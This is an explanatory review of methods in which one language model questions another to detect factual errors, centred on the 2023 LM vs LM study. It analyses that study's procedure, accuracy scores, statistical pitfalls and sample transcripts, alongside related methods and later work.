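# Cross-examination of one language model by another to detect factual errors

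## How one language model cross-examines another

Language models often state falsehoods as fluently as truths. Cross-examination can catch such errors without a reference text. A second model questions the first about its statement, usually over several turns, and judges from the replies whether the statement is true. The name comes from the courtroom, where a lawyer looks for answers that contradict a witness's earlier testimony.

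*LM vs LM* (Cohen, Hamri and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the method with an example from Greek mythology. The first model states that the Greek god of marriage is Hera. The second model asks it four questions: who the Greek god of marriage is, what Zeus's wife is called, whether Hera is associated with marriage, and whether any other gods or goddesses are. The first model answers that the god of marriage is Hymenaeus, and that Hera is Zeus's wife and the goddess of marriage, childbirth and family. It adds that Aphrodite, Eros and Harmonia are also associated with marriage. The second model then asks for more about Hymenaeus, is again told that he is a god of marriage, and concludes that the original statement is incorrect.

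One model, the examinee, makes a statement, called the claim, and another model, the examiner, questions it about the claim. The examiner receives the claim and writes its first questions, which the examinee answers. After reading the answers, the examiner decides whether to ask more, and any questions it adds are called follow-up questions. The request for more about Hymenaeus is a follow-up question, and the examiner could hardly have written it before the examinee mentioned the name. When the examiner has no more questions, it gives a verdict of correct or incorrect on the claim, and a verdict of incorrect is called a rejection.

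The same model can be both examiner and examinee, under different instructions. The examiner usually has no encyclopaedia or search engine to consult, so it relies on the transcript and what it learned in training. Either can lead it to reject a claim. In the Hera case, the examiner may have detected a conflict between two answers, or it may have drawn on information about Hymenaeus from its training. The transcript alone does not show which.

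Errors of this kind persist partly because grading that rewards right answers and deducts nothing for wrong ones gives models an incentive to attempt every question, as the model-testing firm Artificial Analysis (2025) pointed out. In autumn 2026 the firm measured how often leading models guess when they do not know the answer. The rate was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026), and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026). The test, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, calculates this rate by dividing a model's wrong answers by all its responses that were not correct, including refusals and partial answers. The rate is therefore higher than the share of all questions that a model gets wrong. Gemini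 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly, so its 11% rate means it got just under 5% of all questions wrong.

### Why a contradiction is evidence

A contradiction is a pair of statements by the examinee that cannot both be true. In the example, the god of marriage is Hera in the claim and Hymenaeus in the first answer. If only one deity can hold the title, at least one of these statements is false, but the contradiction does not show whether it is the claim, the later answer, or both. Cohen and colleagues quote a question from a 1957 courtroom film, "Were you lying then or are you lying now?", which cannot be answered from the testimony alone.

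The contradiction over Hera is also weaker than it looks, because the examinee's third answer identifies Hera as the goddess of marriage, and a lenient reader could therefore accept the claim. Rejecting it depends on reading "the Greek god of marriage" as a title that only one god can hold. The examiner often has to make this kind of judgement when deciding whether two statements contradict each other.

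A contradiction shows only that at least one of the examinee's statements is false. To conclude that the original claim is false, the examiner needs some reason to expect contradictions to be more common when claims are false. The usual reason is that a model that has learned a fact well has probably encountered it in many wordings and alongside related facts, so different questions about it lead to the same answer. If the model is guessing, the next question may produce a different guess. Cohen and colleagues therefore treat inconsistency as a sign that the examinee was uncertain of its claim.

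Yehuda, Malkiel and colleagues (2024), in *InterrogateLLM*, compare the method to repeated interviews of human suspects, in which people who tell the truth answer from memory and give accounts that vary less than a liar's. They concede that some liars keep their story straight and some honest witnesses misremember. The comparison is also weak because a lying witness usually knows the truth and conceals it, whereas a model that guesses may not know it. Questioning can expose that lack of knowledge, but a model that has thoroughly learned a falsehood has no such gap to expose.

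How much a contradiction should move the verdict is a matter for Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability when new evidence comes in:

P(false | contradiction) = P(contradiction | false) × P(false) ÷ P(contradiction)

The numbers that follow are invented for illustration. Suppose that 30% of an examinee's claims are false, and that contradictions appear in 60% of the examinations of false claims and in 15% of the examinations of true ones. Then

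P(false | contradiction) = (0.60 × 0.30) ÷ (0.60 × 0.30 + 0.15 × 0.70) = 0.18 ÷ 0.285 ≈ 0.63

P(false | no contradiction) = (0.40 × 0.30) ÷ (0.40 × 0.30 + 0.85 × 0.70) = 0.12 ÷ 0.715 ≈ 0.17

For example, out of 1,000 claims, 300 are false and 700 are true. Cross-examination finds contradictions for 180 of the false claims and 105 of the true ones, so 63% of the 285 contradicted claims are false. Of the other 715 claims, 120, or 17%, are false. Finding a contradiction therefore raises the chance that a claim is false from 30% to 63%, and finding none lowers it to 17%, but neither result is close to conclusive.

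Two quantities in this calculation matter for all later methods. The first is the ratio between the two contradiction rates, here 60 to 15, or four to one. Questions help only if they raise that ratio. If the examiner pressed so hard that true claims also produced contradictions 60% of the time, a contradiction would provide no information, and the chance of falsehood would stay at 30%. The second is the starting share of false claims. With the same contradiction rates but only 10% of claims false, a contradiction raises the chance of falsehood to just 31%, so most claims rejected because of a contradiction would be true. A method that works well on a weak model can therefore work badly on a strong one, which makes fewer false claims, even if the questions are equally good.

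The examiner in the Hera case read the transcript and wrote a verdict without doing this arithmetic. Bayes' rule describes how much the transcript should change a reader's belief, but an examiner may give it too much or too little weight.

### How researchers score the verdicts

To measure how often an examiner is right, researchers need claims whose truth they can establish themselves. They usually get these from closed-book question answering, in which a model must answer a factual question from memory, with no passage to read. (Cohen and colleagues also gave no answer options.) The researchers then compare the examiner's verdicts with the correct answers, which the examiner does not see.

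Three figures describe the examiner's performance. Precision is the share of rejected claims that are false. Recall is the share of false claims that the examiner rejects. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, or twice their product divided by their sum. It stays close to the lower figure. For example, an examiner with a precision of 90% and a recall of 20% has an F1 of 33%, although the ordinary average would be 55%.

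In the earlier hypothetical example of a thousand claims, an examiner that rejects a claim exactly when it finds a contradiction has a precision of 63%, a recall of 60%, and an F1 of 62%. The precision matches the result from Bayes' rule because both are the share of false claims among those with a contradiction.

The examiner's F1 of 62% should be compared with that of the reject-all baseline, a detector that calls every claim false. On the invented set of a thousand claims, this baseline has a precision of 30%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 46%, which is 16 points below the examiner's. The baseline's F1 rises steeply as false claims become more common. When Yehuda and colleagues asked a small model, Llama-2 with 7 billion parameters, to name the casts of films, 87% of its answers were false, counting a list as false if it overlapped the true cast by less than 80%. Rejecting all of those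 answers would give an F1 of 93%, so a high F1 on a weak examinee may be very little evidence that the questioning works.

### Methods that resemble cross-examination

Cross-examination is one of several methods that test a model's answers against other answers. The simplest relies on self-consistency, which is agreement among a model's answers when it is asked the same question several times. Cohen and colleagues extend this idea by also checking whether the claim agrees with the examinee's answers to other questions.

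Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) conclude in *SAC3* that self-consistency, meaning that a model gives the same answer each time it is asked, is neither necessary nor sufficient for the answer to be right. In one example, a model was asked three times whether 3691 is a prime number. It said no every time, claiming twice that the number is divisible by 7 and 13 and once that it is divisible by 7 and 19. The number is prime, and the same model answered correctly when the researchers asked instead whether 3691 is divisible only by 1 and itself. In another example, ChatGPT's first answer to a question about US senators was correct, but its resampled answers were wrong.

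SAC3, a method from Zhang and colleagues, resamples the original question, but it also puts reworded versions to the model, and both the original and the reworded versions to a second model. A language model then compares each new question and answer with the original pair, and the share that disagree becomes a suspicion score. The results are reported as AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen false answer gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen true one. Random guessing would give 50%. SAC3 reached 99.4% and 97.0% on two sets of yes-or-no questions. On two sets of open-ended questions it reached 88.0% and 77.2%, beating plain self-consistency, which only resamples the original question, by 13.8 and 6.7 points. The open-ended results are more informative, because one of the yes-or-no sets asked only about prime numbers, so the right answer was always yes, and the researchers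 supplied the false answers themselves.

SAC3 is not cross-examination, because all its questions ask for the same fact and none depends on an earlier answer. When the model answered that 3691 was not prime, a cross-examiner could have followed up by asking what 3691 divided by 7 is.

InterrogateLLM, a method by Yehuda and colleagues, has one or more models reconstruct the original question from the answer, and never questions the examinee about the claim. If a model has named the wrong actors for a film, the list should match some other film or none. The method repeats the reconstruction several times, turns each reconstructed question into a vector (a list of numbers that represents its meaning), and measures how close these vectors are to the original question's vector. A low average similarity marks the answer as suspect. The researchers scored the method by balanced accuracy, the average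 of its success rates on false and on true answers. Rejecting every answer would score 50% on this measure, however many answers are false. On Llama-2's film casts, the method reached 81% when it used several models together, against 63% for SelfCheckGPT, which resamples the answer. On GPT-3's answers about books' authors and dates, its best score was 67%.

Interviews look the most like cross-examination, but their purpose is to grade a model's ability over many questions. The interviewer works from benchmark questions or texts that supply the answers, so it does not have to infer truth from consistency. In *LLM-as-an-Interviewer* (Kim, Suk and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4o rewrites benchmark questions, comments on wrong answers so that the model can revise them, and then asks follow-up questions. The rewriting guards against inflated scores from models that have already seen the test. Versions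 of the open model OLMoE that the researchers had deliberately trained on the test questions averaged 69% on the original mathematics problems and 12% on the rewritten ones. *JudgeAgent* (Shi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) begins with an ordinary benchmark test, in batches of three questions. GPT-4.1 then writes up to three further rounds of easy, medium or hard questions from a collection of reference texts, with the difficulty based on the tested model's running score.

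## The LM vs LM experiment of 2023: procedure and accuracy

Cohen and three colleagues at Tel Aviv University and Google released the founding study of cross-examination between language models in May 2023 and published it that December at EMNLP, a conference on language processing. They used ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo), GPT-3 (text-davinci-003) and LLaMA-7B, a small open model from Meta. These models are now obsolete, so their scores are a poor guide to how well cross-examination would work today. The scores also depend on several of the procedure's less obvious rules.

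### The three stages of an examination

In the first stage, the examiner writes its opening questions, following instructions that differed between models. The researchers told GPT-3 to imagine trying to prove the claim wrong, but told ChatGPT to verify the claim by asking short questions until it was sure. Because only GPT-3 was told to take an adversarial stance, a difference between their scores may come from the instructions as much as from the models. ChatGPT's instructions also described the replies as "background information", although they came from a model that may be wrong.

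The examinee then answers the questions, with an instruction to answer them "regarding your claim". Its context always includes the claim, and in later rounds also some of its earlier answers. It never answers a question in a separate conversation without this context. This may hide some errors, since the examinee can simply repeat a claim that is in its context.

In the second stage, the examiner states, yes or no, whether it has follow-up questions. The loop ends when it has none, or after five turns. Few examinations came near that limit. There were between 1.3 and 1.9 follow-up rounds on average, with little more than one question in each. ChatGPT generated an average of 7.0 questions when examining itself and 6.8 when examining LLaMA, and GPT-3 generated 6.4 when examining itself, so most questions came in the opening batch.

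In the third stage the examiner gives its verdict. Cohen and colleagues searched the reply for "correct" or "incorrect", and for a few equivalents such as "is not true", and counted the claim as rejected if the verdict was unclear. Verdicts were unclear for 14.8% of claims when ChatGPT examined itself, 9.1% when GPT-3 examined itself, and 10.3% when ChatGPT examined LLaMA.

Those percentages are of all claims, and most claims are never rejected, so the default rule accounts for a larger share of rejections. The published scores imply that ChatGPT rejected about a third of its own claims in a single examination. If 14.8% of claims ended without a clear verdict, nearly half of ChatGPT's rejections came from the default rule. The same arithmetic gives about a quarter for GPT-3 and a fifth for LLaMA's claims.

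The rule had some basis, however, because undecided claims were false more often than claims in general. Over all four question sets, ChatGPT made about 4,000 claims, left some 590 undecided and wrongly rejected about 260 true ones. At least 330 of the undecided claims, or 56%, must therefore have been false, compared with 36% of all its claims.

The researchers also tried a majority vote. They ran the examination three times on each claim, with random variation in the examiner's follow-up questions, and rejected the claim if the examiner rejected it in at least two runs. The paper's main scores come from this vote.

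### The claims and the competing methods

The experiment drew 1,000 questions at random from each of four existing collections. LAMA consists of simple facts with a blank to fill in, such as "Bailey Peninsula is located in ____". TriviaQA contains trivia questions, and Natural Questions (NQ) contains real queries from users. PopQA turns facts from a database into questions, many of them about obscure people and works. The examinee phrased each answer as a claim.

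To decide which claims were true, Cohen and colleagues checked whether each claim contained the known answer or a listed alias of it. They then read every claim that had failed this check, corrected mistakes and removed ambiguous claims. They do not describe a similar review of the claims that passed, so a claim that contained the right name next to an error could have counted as true. Some labels were also a matter of opinion. One claim credited a song to a single songwriter who had written it with two others. Cohen and colleagues called this claim correct in the preprint, but in the published version they called it only partly correct and labeled it incorrect.

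ChatGPT examined itself, GPT-3 examined itself, and ChatGPT examined LLaMA. The researchers also tried LLaMA as an examiner. It did not work well, possibly because it was less specialised in following instructions, so they left out those results.

They compared cross-examination with four cheaper methods:

- "Are you sure?" puts that question to the examinee straight after its claim, and rejects the claim if the answer is no.
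- "I don't know" adds an instruction to the original question, telling the examinee to reply "I don't know" if it is unsure. Such a reply counts as a rejection.
- In-context "I don't know" first shows the examinee some worked examples, a few of which have "I don't know" as the answer.
- The confidence-based method multiplies the probabilities that the examinee assigned to the words of its answer, and rejects the claim if the product falls below a threshold.

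Only the first two could be used with ChatGPT, because its interface did not reveal probabilities and it often failed to follow the task when given worked examples.

### Accuracy of the verdicts

The table gives the results of the three-run vote, in percent. The reject-all and balanced accuracy columns are calculated from the published figures. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on false and true claims.

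| Examiner and examinee | Questions | False claims | Precision | Recall | F1 | Best competing F1 | Reject-all F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT on itself | LAMA | 19.1 | 86.6 | 75.8 | 80.8 | 50.7 | 32.1 | 86.5 |
| | TriviaQA | 22.8 | 84.5 | 80.8 | 82.6 | 56.2 | 37.1 | 88.2 |
| | NQ | 46.7 | 82.3 | 76.1 | 79.1 | 61.6 | 63.7 | 80.9 |
| | PopQA | 54.4 | 87.0 | 84.0 | 85.4 | 65.2 | 70.5 | 84.5 |
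| GPT-3 on itself | LAMA | 20.2 | 80.7 | 77.9 | 79.3 | 56.2 | 33.6 | 86.6 |
| | TriviaQA | 25.8 | 83.1 | 72.1 | 77.2 | 60.1 | 41.0 | 83.5 |
| | NQ | 49.9 | 79.3 | 76.8 | 78.0 | 63.4 | 66.6 | 78.4 |
| | PopQA | 56.1 | 82.2 | 71.4 | 76.4 | 64.9 | 71.9 | 75.8 |
| ChatGPT on LLaMA | LAMA | 46.1 | 82.9 | 73.9 | 78.1 | 64.0 | 63.1 | 80.4 |
| | TriviaQA | 51.6 | 80.3 | 76.8 | 78.5 | 68.4 | 68.1 | 78.4 |
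| | NQ | 66.2 | 83.7 | 74.2 | 78.7 | 63.9 | 79.7 | 72.9 |
| | PopQA | 75.1 | 88.3 | 77.4 | 82.5 | 58.6 | 85.8 | 73.2 |

The vote beat the best competing method in all twelve cases, by between 10 and 30 points of F1. Cohen and colleagues summarise their results as a recall above 70% with a precision above 80%, which is true of the vote except for GPT-3's precision of 79.3% on NQ. A single examination is less accurate throughout and does not fit that summary. With one run on NQ, GPT-3 had a precision of 70.5% and a recall of 66.6%.

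The preprint and the published version report the same main scores and contain the same two misprints in ChatGPT's results. The F1 for "Are you sure?" on PopQA appears as 63.9%, but the precision and recall beside it give 49.1%. The F1 for a single cross-examination on NQ appears as 77.7%, but recalculating it gives 74.7%.

ChatGPT's NQ results are also inconsistent between the main table and the appendix. The appendix scores the same verdicts by how well they identify true claims, and its figures match the main ones on the other three question sets. On NQ, they imply a precision of about 86% and a recall of about 82%, but the table above gives 82.3% and 76.1%. These problems do not change which method came first, but small differences in that row mean little.

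### One result in counts

On PopQA, 45.6% of ChatGPT's answers were right, so 1,000 claims would include 456 true and 544 false ones. A recall of 84.0% means that the vote rejects 457 of the false claims. A precision of 87.0% means that it rejects about 525 claims in total, so the other 68 are true. The vote accepts the remaining 475 claims, of which 388 are true and 87 are false.

A user who relied only on the accepted claims would therefore be right 82% of the time instead of 46%. But more than half of the questions would go unanswered, including 68 that ChatGPT had answered correctly.

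On PopQA, the vote rejected 84% of the false claims and 15% of the true ones, a ratio between five and six to one. On LAMA, it rejected 76% of the false claims and under 3% of the true ones, a ratio of about 27 to one. False claims were almost three times as common on PopQA, so precision would have been much lower on LAMA if the ratio had stayed the same. Because the ratio was higher on LAMA, precision was nearly the same on both sets, at 87.0% and 86.6%. The facts in LAMA are probably so familiar that ChatGPT rarely gave answers that cast doubt on a true claim, or rarely doubted one as examiner.

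### Comparison with rejecting every claim

The reject-all baseline has a recall of 100%, and its precision equals the share of false claims, p. Its F1 is therefore

F1 = 2 × p × 1 ÷ (p + 1) = 2p ÷ (1 + p)

For ChatGPT on PopQA, p is 0.544 and the baseline of rejecting every claim has an F1 of 70.5%, 15 points below the vote's 85.4%. For LLaMA on PopQA, p is 0.751 and the baseline's 85.8% beats the vote's 82.5%. The baseline also narrowly beats the vote on LLaMA's NQ claims. ChatGPT's vote on LAMA has an F1 of 80.8%, lower than LLaMA's on PopQA, but it exceeds its baseline by nearly 49 points, so ranking these results by F1 alone would put them in the wrong order.

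Questioning LLaMA was still informative. Rejecting all of its PopQA claims gives a precision of 75.1%, while the vote reached 88.3%. The vote rejected about 658 claims, of which 581 were false. It accepted 342, and half of those were true, compared with a quarter of the claims before the examination. F1 hardly reflects this improvement because it gives no direct credit for accepting true claims. Balanced accuracy does give that credit, and is 73% for the vote and 50% for rejecting everything. But 73% is a much weaker result than the F1 suggests, since the vote rejected 31% of LLaMA's true claims.

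On NQ and PopQA, none of the competing methods scored as high as rejecting every claim would have, for any examinee. This is especially strange for the confidence-based method, because Cohen and colleagues chose its threshold to maximise F1 on training data and could have chosen one that rejects every claim. On LLaMA's PopQA claims, the method scored 58.6%, 27 points below what that threshold would have achieved. The training questions may have been very different from the test questions, or something may have gone wrong in the tuning, but the researchers do not discuss it. In either case, cross-examination's 24-point lead over the best competing method on that set is weak evidence in its favour.

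### The effect of follow-up questions

Follow-up questions most clearly distinguish cross-examination from a fixed list of questions, so Cohen and colleagues repeated the experiment without them. They report a large drop for GPT-3, from 78.0% to 68.3% on NQ and from 77.2% to 71.1% on TriviaQA. However, this comparison appears to remove the three-run vote as well as the follow-up questions. The higher figure in each pair comes from the vote, while the lower one appears to come from a single run. The only random variation they describe is in the follow-up questions, so without these the three examinations would be identical.

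Comparing single runs with each other gives very different results. The table shows how many F1 points each pairing lost without follow-up questions, using the recalculated score for ChatGPT's single run on NQ.

| Examiner and examinee | Compared with | LAMA | TriviaQA | NQ | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT on itself | One run | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| | Three-run vote | 5.7 | 7.1 | 5.7 | 8.0 |
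| GPT-3 on itself | One run | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 3.9 |
| | Three-run vote | 5.6 | 6.1 | 9.7 | 8.1 |
| ChatGPT on LLaMA | One run | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| | Three-run vote | 6.1 | 3.9 | 8.0 | 5.4 |

For GPT-3, the loss is between 0.2 and 3.9 points. Cohen and colleagues also report a fall in GPT-3's recall, but this too depends on the comparison with the vote. Compared with a single run, removing the follow-up questions lowered precision by 2.4 to 4.6 points but slightly raised recall on three of the four question sets. So at least for GPT-3, the follow-up questions seem to have done more to clear true claims than to expose false ones.

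Differences this small are hard to interpret because the researchers give no margins of error. On LAMA, only 191 of ChatGPT's claims were false, so its recall has a margin of about six points either way. A comparison on the same claims is more precise, but a loss of 0.2 or 0.4 points could easily be chance. Still, all twelve single-run comparisons favour follow-up questions, and the largest gain in each pairing is on PopQA. These results suggest that follow-up questions help slightly, and most on obscure facts.

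Voting had a bigger effect, raising both precision and recall in every case and adding between 3 and 10 points of F1. Follow-up questions may have contributed to this gain by supplying the variation that made voting worthwhile. But the researchers did not test whether voting over three short examinations with different opening questions would have done just as well.

### The missing control

Cohen and colleagues never tested an examiner that judges the claim without asking any questions, which would have been the simplest control and easy to run. Without it, their results cannot show how much of the accuracy comes from the examinee's answers and how much from what the examiner already knew. Between the preprint and the published version, they added a sentence saying that further analysis must establish whether the examiner uses the examination in its decisions.

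The closest substitute is the question "Are you sure?" in the two pairings where a model examined itself. ChatGPT rejected between 18% and 36% of its own false claims when asked this question, and between 71% and 77% in a single cross-examination. The same model made both sets of verdicts, so the gap cannot come from an examiner with better knowledge. This is the paper's best evidence that the questions matter.

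The comparison is not conclusive, because the two methods differ in other ways. With "Are you sure?", ChatGPT had to reject a claim it had just made, whereas the examiner was given the claim as someone else's. The examiner also used the rule that counts an unclear verdict as a rejection. A prompt to check someone else's claim, with the same rule but no questions, might have closed some of the gap.

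The control matters most for the LLaMA results, because all the competing methods used LLaMA alone, while the cross-examination also used ChatGPT. ChatGPT answered 45.6% of the PopQA questions correctly and LLaMA only 24.9%.

ChatGPT could instead have answered each PopQA question itself and rejected any claim by LLaMA that differed from its own answer. As an invented example, if it had correctly answered 75% of the questions that LLaMA got right and repeated 15% of LLaMA's errors, it would have rejected 638 of the 751 false claims and 62 of the 249 true ones. Its precision would have been 91%, its recall 85% and its F1 88%, compared with an F1 of 82.5% for the vote, which used about 20 questions per claim. Less favourable percentages would have given a lower F1, and only an experiment could show how well this method actually performs.

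ChatGPT's balanced accuracy was 6 to 11 points lower on LLaMA's claims than on its own on all four question sets. This suggests that ChatGPT was not relying on its knowledge alone, because if it had been, the weaker model's errors should have been easier to spot. LLaMA's unreliable answers during the examination may have made ChatGPT's verdicts worse, but differences between the two models' claims could also explain the gap.

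### Deliberately false claims and an examinee with sources

In another test, Cohen and colleagues told GPT-3 and ChatGPT to answer the questions wrongly, and then cross-examined the resulting claims. With the vote, ChatGPT rejected 87.1% of these on LAMA, 98.6% on TriviaQA, 94.2% on NQ and 93.9% on PopQA. GPT-3 rejected 75.8%, 98.5%, 92.0% and 88.0%, respectively. The test included no true claims, so the figures don't measure how often an examiner wrongly rejects them, and one that rejected everything would have scored 100%.

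ChatGPT caught between 10 and 18 percentage points more of the false answers given on instruction than of its ordinary errors. GPT-3 caught between 15 and 26 points more, except on LAMA, where it caught slightly fewer. A model told to give a wrong answer can often produce the right one when questioned, but a model that makes an ordinary error may have no right answer to produce.

Some of the falsehoods were also so easy that an examiner would hardly need questions to reject them. One placed the town of Fontenay in Antarctica, and another attributed Windows to Apple. At least one was not clearly false. "Red Velvet is a type of cake" counted as an error because the question was about music. The researchers say they checked all these claims by hand.

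The published version adds an experiment in which GPT-3 answered each NQ question using three Wikipedia passages supplied by a search system. Its accuracy rose from 50.1% to 66.4%. GPT-3 then acted as examiner without the passages, with a precision of 87.5% and a recall of 75.7%. Precision was 8 points higher and recall 1 point lower than with the vote on unaided answers. The examiner wrongly rejected about 5% of the true claims, down from 20%.

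This result is encouraging because the examinee made fewer errors and the verdicts became more precise. The reject-all baseline also falls to 50.3%, while cross-examination has an F1 of 81.2% (the printed figure is 80.3%, which does not match the precision and recall). However, the researchers do not say whether GPT-3 still had the passages in its context when it answered the examiner's questions. If it did, the examiner was indirectly getting information from Wikipedia, and the test reveals less about questioning a model that has only its memory.

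### Cost

Cross-examination needs many more model calls than the competing methods. A single examination takes about 14 calls, because seven questions are put one at a time and the opening questions, the follow-up questions and the verdict are requested separately. The vote takes up to three times as many, while asking "Are you sure?" takes one. Cohen and colleagues list cost as a limitation of their method, and they used only 1,000 questions from each collection because of it.

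LM vs LM tested a cheaper method that asked "Are you sure?" first and cross-examined only the claims that the examinee no longer stood by. It performed badly because ChatGPT stood by most of its false claims when asked, so the examiner never questioned them. On PopQA, only 49.0% of the ChatGPT claims that this method accepted were true, compared with 81.7% for the full vote and 45.6% of all claims before any check.

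### Later models

No full repetition of the experiment on models from 2025 or 2026 appears to have been published. *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It reran two of the competing methods, "Are you sure?" and in-context "I don't know", but not the cross-examination itself. The study tested nine models, including GPT-5.1, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-8B, on six sets of multi-step questions, such as which founding member of the European Union has the northernmost capital.

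Madhwal and colleagues report AUROC as well as F1 because AUROC depends less on how often the model is wrong. For a method that only accepts or rejects, AUROC equals balanced accuracy. The "Are you sure?" test scored between 61% and 74% on GPT-5.1, while the 2023 figures for ChatGPT work out at 58% to 62%. The questions were different, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no reason to think the test has become a strong one for newer models.

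The study also shows that F1 can be misleading when comparing results across models. "Are you sure?" had an F1 of 70% to 88% on Qwen3-8B and 38% to 66% on GPT-5.1, a much stronger model, although its average AUROC was only about one point higher on Qwen3-8B. Qwen3-8B answered only 11.6% of one question set correctly, so rejecting all its answers there would have given an F1 of 94%.

Madhwal and colleagues propose a method that is closer to cross-examination. The model answers a question directly, then answers it again through a series of simpler questions, and the method rejects the direct answer if the two disagree. The method had an AUROC of 65% to 81% on GPT-5.1. But the simpler questions came from a plan that people had checked in advance, so the result does not show whether a current model could choose good questions as an examiner. Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026), in *Trust but Verify*,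 let recent models write the challenges, but in a different protocol with multiple-choice questions.

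## The examiner's questions and the examinations that went wrong

Cohen and colleagues also read 96 examinations to learn what the examiners asked and why some of their verdicts were wrong, which accuracy scores do not show. ChatGPT was the examiner in half of them and GPT-3 in the other half. For each examiner, the researchers picked six right verdicts and six wrong ones from each of the four question sets.

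Picking equal numbers gave the researchers plenty of failures to study, but made failures far more common than in the experiment. Judging by the published scores, between 8% and 31% of verdicts were wrong when the two models examined themselves once, depending on the model and the question set. In the sample, 50% were wrong. The percentages that follow therefore describe only these 96 transcripts, not how often something happens in an ordinary examination. They are also rough, because with 48 transcripts per examiner, a figure of 50% has a margin of about 14 points either way. The researchers also do not report how many people read the transcripts or how often the readers agreed.

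### What the examiners asked

The researchers describe five kinds of question. One examination could contain several of them, so the columns do not add up to 100%. A dash means that the paper gives no figure.

| Kind of question | ChatGPT, all examinations | ChatGPT, correct detections | GPT-3, all examinations | GPT-3, correct detections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing the claim | about 60% | – | about 60% | – |
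| Repeating a question in other words | about 50% | – | about 50% | – |
| Testing an implication | – | 87.5% | – | 70% |
| Breaking the claim into parts | about 75% | 70% | about 10% | 33% |
| Asking for evidence | about 30% | – | about 30% | – |

**Rephrasing the claim** means asking for the same fact again. When the examinee claimed that the first *Fast and Furious* film came out in 2001, the examiner asked what year it came out. This can expose a guess but not a wrong year that the examinee has learned. The examinee may also just copy the year from its claim.

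**Repeating a question in other words** lets the examiner compare two answers with each other as well as with the original claim. For the film *Winner*, the examiner asked for the name of the screenwriter credited with the screenplay, and then asked who "is credited with writing the screenplay". The wordings are so similar that only a very unstable answer would change between them. The test is weaker still if the examinee answers both questions in one reply, because a model that has just written a name will usually write it again a line later. The paper describes asking questions one at a time, but in the ChatGPT transcripts it prints, the examinee answers five questions in a single numbered reply.

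**Testing an implication** means asking about something that must be true if the claim is true. The examinee claimed that Ben Affleck directed *The Town*, and the examiner asked whether Affleck is known for directing any films. A "no" would be strong evidence against the claim, but a "yes" is only weak evidence for it, because a model that names the wrong director will usually name someone who has directed something. As an invented example, suppose the examinee answers "yes" for 98% of true claims and 80% of false ones, and 30% of its claims are false. By Bayes' rule, a "no" raises the chance that the claim is false from 30% to 81%, while a "yes" lowers it only to 26%.

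The implication also has to follow from the claim. In another examination, ChatGPT claimed that Augustus was the first Roman emperor to wear a beard. As examiner, it asked whether beards were common among Roman emperors. The answer was no, and the examiner later cited this as a reason to reject the claim. But the first bearded emperor could easily have been an exception. The examiner never asked which emperor was the first to wear a beard.

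**Breaking the claim into parts** replaces one question with several easier ones. The examinee claimed that Edmund is the second oldest of the four Pevensie children in *The Lion, the Witch and the Wardrobe*, but the second oldest is Susan. The examiner asked for the children's birth order, then their ages, and then which child comes second in the list. An examinee that can give the correct birth order will contradict its original claim, exposing a mistake that a rephrased question might have missed.

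This method's weakness is that it needs a right answer to every part. If three answers each have a 90% chance of being right, and the errors are independent, all three will be right only 73% of the time.

The examiner can **ask for evidence** that supports the claim, for example by asking whether any documentation shows that Bill Blake wrote the screenplay of *Cover Up*. This can work when the examinee admits that it knows of none. ChatGPT conceded that no known record or painting shows Augustus with a beard, which was the best reason in the transcript for rejecting the claim. But an examinee without a search tool cannot look anything up, so any evidence it cites is another unchecked statement from the same model.

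### Whether breaking claims into parts helped ChatGPT

With the three-run vote, ChatGPT's F1 as its own examiner was 1 to 9 points higher than GPT-3's. Cohen and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT's tendency to break claims into parts might be a key reason.

The sample gives this idea only limited support. If breaking up claims led to correct verdicts, it should be more common in ChatGPT's correct detections than in its other examinations. It was slightly less common, appearing in 70% of correct detections and about 75% of all examinations. The difference is too small to mean anything, but it is in the wrong direction.

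GPT-3's figures fit the idea better, at 33% of correct detections and about 10% of all examinations. But 10% of 48 examinations is only about five. A third of GPT-3's 24 correct verdicts would be eight, which is more than five, so "correct detections" presumably means only the false claims it rightly rejected. The pattern for GPT-3 therefore depends on four or five transcripts.

The examiners' different instructions may also have contributed, because ChatGPT was told to ask short questions, which encourages it to split up a claim. The researchers did not give one model both sets of instructions, so they could not tell whether the splitting mattered.

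Later research on fact-checking gives mixed results for splitting claims. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) used real-world claims that people had split into parts and matched with evidence. Checking the parts improved the verdict on the whole claim when each part had its own evidence and a reliable verdict. Splitting could make no difference, or make the overall verdict worse, when the verdicts on the parts were unreliable or the evidence was not specific to them. *Think Right, Not More* (2025) split claims about numbers into yes-or-no questions and found that accuracy fell, mainly because some questions concerned side issues and drew the model away from the fact in dispute.

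Both studies checked claims against evidence, which a cross-examiner does not have. It judges the parts of a claim from the examinee's own answers, so its situation is closer to the unreliable condition, in which splitting claims did not help.

### How often the examinee answered wrongly

Cohen and colleagues also counted the examinations in which the examinee answered at least one of the examiner's questions wrongly. It did so in about half of the examinations in which the examiner rightly rejected a false claim, and in about 80% of those in which the examiner accepted one. For true claims the figure was about 14%, but 45% when the examiner wrongly rejected the claim.

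False claims were therefore easier to catch when the examinee answered the questions correctly. Because the sample is balanced, estimating the size of this effect requires a typical success rate. Suppose an examiner catches 75 of 100 false claims, which is close to ChatGPT's recall in a single examination. The examinee would give a wrong answer for about 37.5 of the 75 caught claims and 20 of the 25 missed ones. The examiner would then catch 65% of the false claims when the examinee gave a wrong answer (37.5 of 57.5) and 88% when it did not (37.5 of 42.5).

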